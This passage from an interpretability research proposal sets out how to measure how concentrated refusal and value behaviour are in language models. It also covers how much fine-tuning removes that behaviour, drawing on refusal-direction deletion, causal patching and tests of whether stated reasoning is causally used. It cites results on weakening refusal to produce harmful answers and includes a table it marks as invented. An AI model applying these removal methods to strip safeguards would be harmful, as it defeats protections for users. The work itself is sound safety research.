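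The result depends on what counts as a part. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads and 24,576 MLP neurons, and when *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled them to search for important parts, it found almost only MLP neurons. The search worked once it combined the neurons into larger groups. For safety behaviour, it would be simplest to calculate one ratio for attention heads and another for whole MLP layers.

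Measurement noise can make a concentrated mechanism look distributed. Suppose one part of a 1,000-part network has an effect of 1 and the other 999 have none, but error gives each of those a measured effect of 0.01. The ratio, which is the square of the summed effects divided by the sum of their squares, is then about 110 when it should be 1. A model with noisier measurements would therefore seem to have more widely spread behaviour. To guard against this, researchers can measure every effect on two separate sets of requests and keep only those that agree across both sets and exceed the effect of patching between two requests of the same kind.

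Longer answers cause a similar problem. If researchers patch each head at every token before the decision, they have 20 times as many effects to count for a model that writes 100 tokens as for one that writes five, so the ratio could be up to 20 times higher even if the same heads produce the decision. Using neutral text of equal length removes most of this difference, and patching only at the token just before the decision removes the rest.

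Patching one part at a time also misses backups, so a further check is to patch the highest-ranked parts together and compare the effect with that of patching the same number of randomly chosen parts. If the mechanism is truly distributed, the random sets should do nearly as well as the top-ranked ones. *Representations in Motion* (2026) ran this test with up to 30 attention heads. A handful of top-ranked heads recovered most of the effect on the model's answers, while random heads recovered almost none.

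The ranking may be unstable. In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), 84% of attention heads clearly helped or hindered a task with at least one random seed, but only a small fraction did so with every seed. A part may matter in one analysis but not in another because a different part can do the same job.

Before relying on the ratio, researchers should test it where they already know roughly what to expect. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) traced most of the causal effect on a model's preferences about time to two attention layers and two MLPs, so the ratio for those preferences should be low. *LACUNA* (2026) tests methods that locate knowledge in the weights. It fixes which weights will store some knowledge before the model sees the data, so the right answer doesn't depend on the method being tested. Researchers could similarly restrict one model's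 safety training to a single layer, although a change stored in one layer can still act through later ones.

The experiment doesn't require a full explanation of how the model works, because it only has to compare effects between models that share an architecture and a starting point. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding models' mechanisms, which has proved difficult.

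### Deleting a direction for each behaviour

To complete the one-sided deletion test by Minder and colleagues, researchers need a direction for value choices, found by the same method as the refusal direction. One way is to sort cases by outcome, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* did for refusal. The refusal direction is then the average activation before refusals minus the average before compliance, and the value direction is the average before aligned choices minus the average before misaligned ones. The order of the options has to vary, because if the aligned option is always labelled A, the value direction might represent the letter instead of the choice. Adding each direction should also make the corresponding behaviour more likely on new cases.

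Suppose deleting the refusal direction removes 80% of the gain in log-odds that training produced for refusals, and 10% of the gain for aligned choices. If deleting the value direction removes 10% of the gain for refusals and 80% of the gain for aligned choices, the two behaviours are separate but neither is deeper. If it instead removes only 15% of the gain for aligned choices, those choices are harder than refusals to remove by deleting a single direction. But the search may have missed the right direction, so this second conclusion would need support from searches that look for several directions at once.

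A random direction is a weak control. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, it carries very little of the activation, so deleting it will do almost nothing. A better control is a direction that carries about as much of the activation as the direction being tested but concerns something else, such as the difference between long and short requests.

The deletions must also cover the same layers. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tried to weaken refusal in Gemma-2-9B either by deleting sparse autoencoder features at one layer or by pushing activations along a refusal direction at all layers. Deleting the features seemed more efficient for the same total change in the activations. When both interventions acted on the same layer, the result reversed, and pushing along the refusal direction produced coherent harmful answers up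 to 29 percentage points more often.

Tests need to measure damage to general ability separately, especially in models that write out their reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that deleting a refusal direction worked less reliably in four reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced the reasoning models' performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. A model that chooses badly in dilemmas after such a deletion may just have become worse at understanding them.

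### Measuring removal cost

Researchers would plot the strength of the trained behaviour against the number of further training examples, once for ordinary instructions and once for examples that contradict the behaviour. They would measure how hard the behaviour is to remove by the number of examples needed to undo half the gain from safety training. If safety training raised the log-odds of refusal from −1 to 5, half the gain is gone when the log-odds fall to 2. Researchers would also plot the same results against the drift in the model's outputs.

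Teaching the models an invented rulebook as well could help separate the loss of refusal from general forgetting. The rules might determine, for instance, which of two parcels a fictional postal service sends first. The models would learn them in the same training runs, with the same number of examples, the same loss and the same kind of text before the decision. Each question would have two options, as a dilemma does.

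Researchers should also record which other abilities each model loses when its safety behaviour is removed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the removal methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods, models with less entangled representations lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. Mixing safety with other abilities might therefore make removal more damaging without making it any slower. That damage matters to someone who wants a capable model that no longer refuses.

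### Checking whether the reasons do the work

Even if training on reasons makes behaviour more persistent, the model may not be using those reasons. The usual test is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this test with a stricter one, on tasks in which Qwen3-4B looked up a chain of invented facts and wrote down each step. When they edited a step in the text, the answer changed to the predicted one 88.2% of the time. When they left the text alone and patched in the activations for a different step, the answer changed as predicted 76.9% of the time, against 11.3% when they patched a random position.

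The gap between the tests was largest on the easiest problems, at about 20 percentage points. Editing the text may overstate how much a model uses its own reasoning, because the model can reread the altered words. The experiment should therefore include both tests.

The difficulty of the cases also matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) changed one step in correct reasoning by Gemma-2-9B and let the model continue.

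| Test | Accuracy without alterations | Followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On problems the model found easy, it mostly reached the right answer despite the error. A model trained on reasons might likewise ignore altered reasons if the dilemmas are easy, so the experiment needs cases where its decisions are close. Researchers should also score the final decision, not how the model reached it. Jia and Mu used a language model as a judge to sort the correct answers by whether the tested model had silently ignored the error or had noticed and corrected it. The share classed as silently ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions.

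*MoReBench* (2025) provides some evidence from moral cases. Experts wrote reasoning for both possible actions in 30 dilemmas. Researchers then replaced each model's own reasoning with expert reasoning that either agreed or disagreed with its choice. The agreeing version serves as a control, showing how often a choice changes merely because somebody else wrote the reasons. The researchers concluded that the content of the reasoning can materially influence the choice.

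Altered reasons should concern something the request doesn't specify, such as how likely a harm is or whether anyone has agreed to a risk. They shouldn't contradict the request, because a model that weighs reasons well ought to ignore a change that does. They should also leave out any verdict, because the model could copy it. The measure would be how often a relevant change reverses the decision, minus how often an irrelevant change of the same length does.

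A model's reasoning and its answer can also fail separately. Hu and colleagues found that about 15% of their reasoning-trained model's failures combined correct reasoning with an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning with a safe one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's written reasoning can stay correct while its answer changes under pressure from a user. Recording both the reasoning and the answer during the removal training would show which fails first.

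A model that ignores changes to its written reasoning may still weigh reasons internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For such a model, a better test would be to change facts in the request and use patching to find where those facts affect the decision.

### What the results would mean

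| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Preferences lower both spread and removal cost, reasons raise both, and decisions follow the reasons | Supports the whole hypothesis |
| Preferences leave spread or removal cost at least as high as imitation does | Refutes the half about preferences |
| Reasons leave spread or removal cost no higher than neutral text does | Refutes the half about reasons |
| Reasons raise both, but decisions ignore relevant changes to the reasons | Training on reasons helps, but perhaps not through evaluative reasoning |
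| Spread and removal cost change independently of each other | The two are unrelated, at least in these models |
| Early reflections raise both more than late ones do | Timing matters as well as the training method |

Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example a 25% change in the effort needed to remove the behaviour, and claim a refutation only if their results rule out a difference of that size. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because small or noisy experiments often miss real ones.

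The following results are invented to show how the analysis would work. The last column gives the share of decisions that changed when researchers altered the preceding text, minus the share that changed after irrelevant edits.

| Training (invented results) | Participation ratio | Examples to halve refusal | Examples to halve the parcel skill | Decisions that followed the altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
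| Imitation only | 12 | 200 | 400 | 1% |
| Preferences | 14 | 400 | 420 | 2% |
| Reasons | 25 | 210 | 410 | 35% |
| Preferences and reasons | 27 | 420 | 400 | 38% |

Adding preference training doubles the effort needed to remove the behaviour, from 200 to 400 without reasons and from 210 to 420 with them, but raises the participation ratio by only 2 in each case. Adding reasons raises the ratio by 13 and the removal effort by 5%, with or without preference training, so the two factors don't interact.

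These figures would refute the part of the hypothesis about preferences, because preference training made refusal harder to remove and no more concentrated. The part about reasons would be right that refusal is more widely spread but wrong that it is harder to remove. The models did use the reasons they were taught, so a failure to learn them can't explain why refusal was easy to remove. The parcel skill is about equally hard to remove from every model, which suggests that preference training protected refusal specifically and did not slow forgetting in general.

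Across the four models, the correlation between spread and difficulty of removal is 0.22, but four points are too few to show much. The effects of the two factors are more informative, since one changed the spread and the other changed the difficulty of removal. In a real experiment, the same calculation for value choices might give a different result.

### Why spread might not predict removal

Such a result would not be very surprising, given what Hase and colleagues found about facts in GPT-J. However, their edits worked at almost every layer they tested, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation in success for a fact's location to explain. To avoid this ceiling, researchers should look for the smallest edit at each location that removes a safety behaviour, instead of checking whether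 a strong edit works.

Hase and colleagues also point out that a successful edit in the expected place doesn't show that the place was necessary or the best choice. The experiment should therefore apply edits of equal size to the parts with the largest effects and to random parts in the same layers. If both work equally well, patching has identified parts involved in the behaviour but not where the behaviour is vulnerable.

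The function of the parts might matter more than their number. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the MLPs where a model looks up a fact from the later parts that extract it for the answer. It hypothesises that edits to the lookup stage should be more robust, because editing only the extraction stage leaves the fact in the residual stream, where it could still reach the answer by another route. The corresponding distinction for safety is between parts that recognise harm and parts that turn that recognition into a refusal. Two models with the same participation ratio could differ greatly in which of these stages contains the important parts.

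### Errors in judging the answers

Further training can leave a model unable to write sensible answers, which makes curves of how much training it takes to remove safety behaviour unreliable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four chat models on harmless tasks, including school science questions with single-letter answers. Afterwards, some of the models also answered safety questions with a single letter, and a safety classifier judged many of these answers unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 27.0% to 48.7% because the classifier counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

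A judge can also make the opposite error by counting every useless answer as safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns a text a low probability. Luo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is both unsafe and coherent. The removal experiment should count incoherent answers separately, as neither refusals nor harmful answers.

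The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on one set of harmful requests and more on another. Scoring answers for compliance also gave higher rates than scoring them for harm, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving harmful help. Removal curves should therefore use at least two sets of requests and two judges, and people should check a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree.

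### What small models can show

Small models make the experiment affordable, but they may work differently from large ones. In the smallest model that Luo and colleagues tested, with 2 billion weights, deleting features seemed to produce many harmful answers, but a second judge did not confirm most of them, and the model's reasoning had collapsed. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that Qwen3-1.7B used its written steps less than the 4-billion-weight model did. Its answers followed a patched step 68% of the time on two-step problems but only 30% on six-step ones. A 3-billion-weight model might therefore fail to use moral reasons that a larger model would use.

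Models trained for research can also be inconsistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading commercial models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same questions several times, but models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes often did. If a model chooses honesty in a dilemma on one attempt and deception on the next, it may have no stable value to locate or remove. Repeating each dilemma with different wording would show which models are consistent enough to include in the test.

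Researchers could repeat the post-training part of the experiment on open models with 8 billion and about 30 billion weights. If reasons made behaviour harder to remove by a factor of 1.1 at 3 billion weights, 1.5 at 8 billion and 2 at 30 billion, results from the small models alone would have understated the effect in larger ones. If the factor stayed the same, a similar factor in still larger models would be more reasonable to expect, though those models also get much more reinforcement learning than this design includes.
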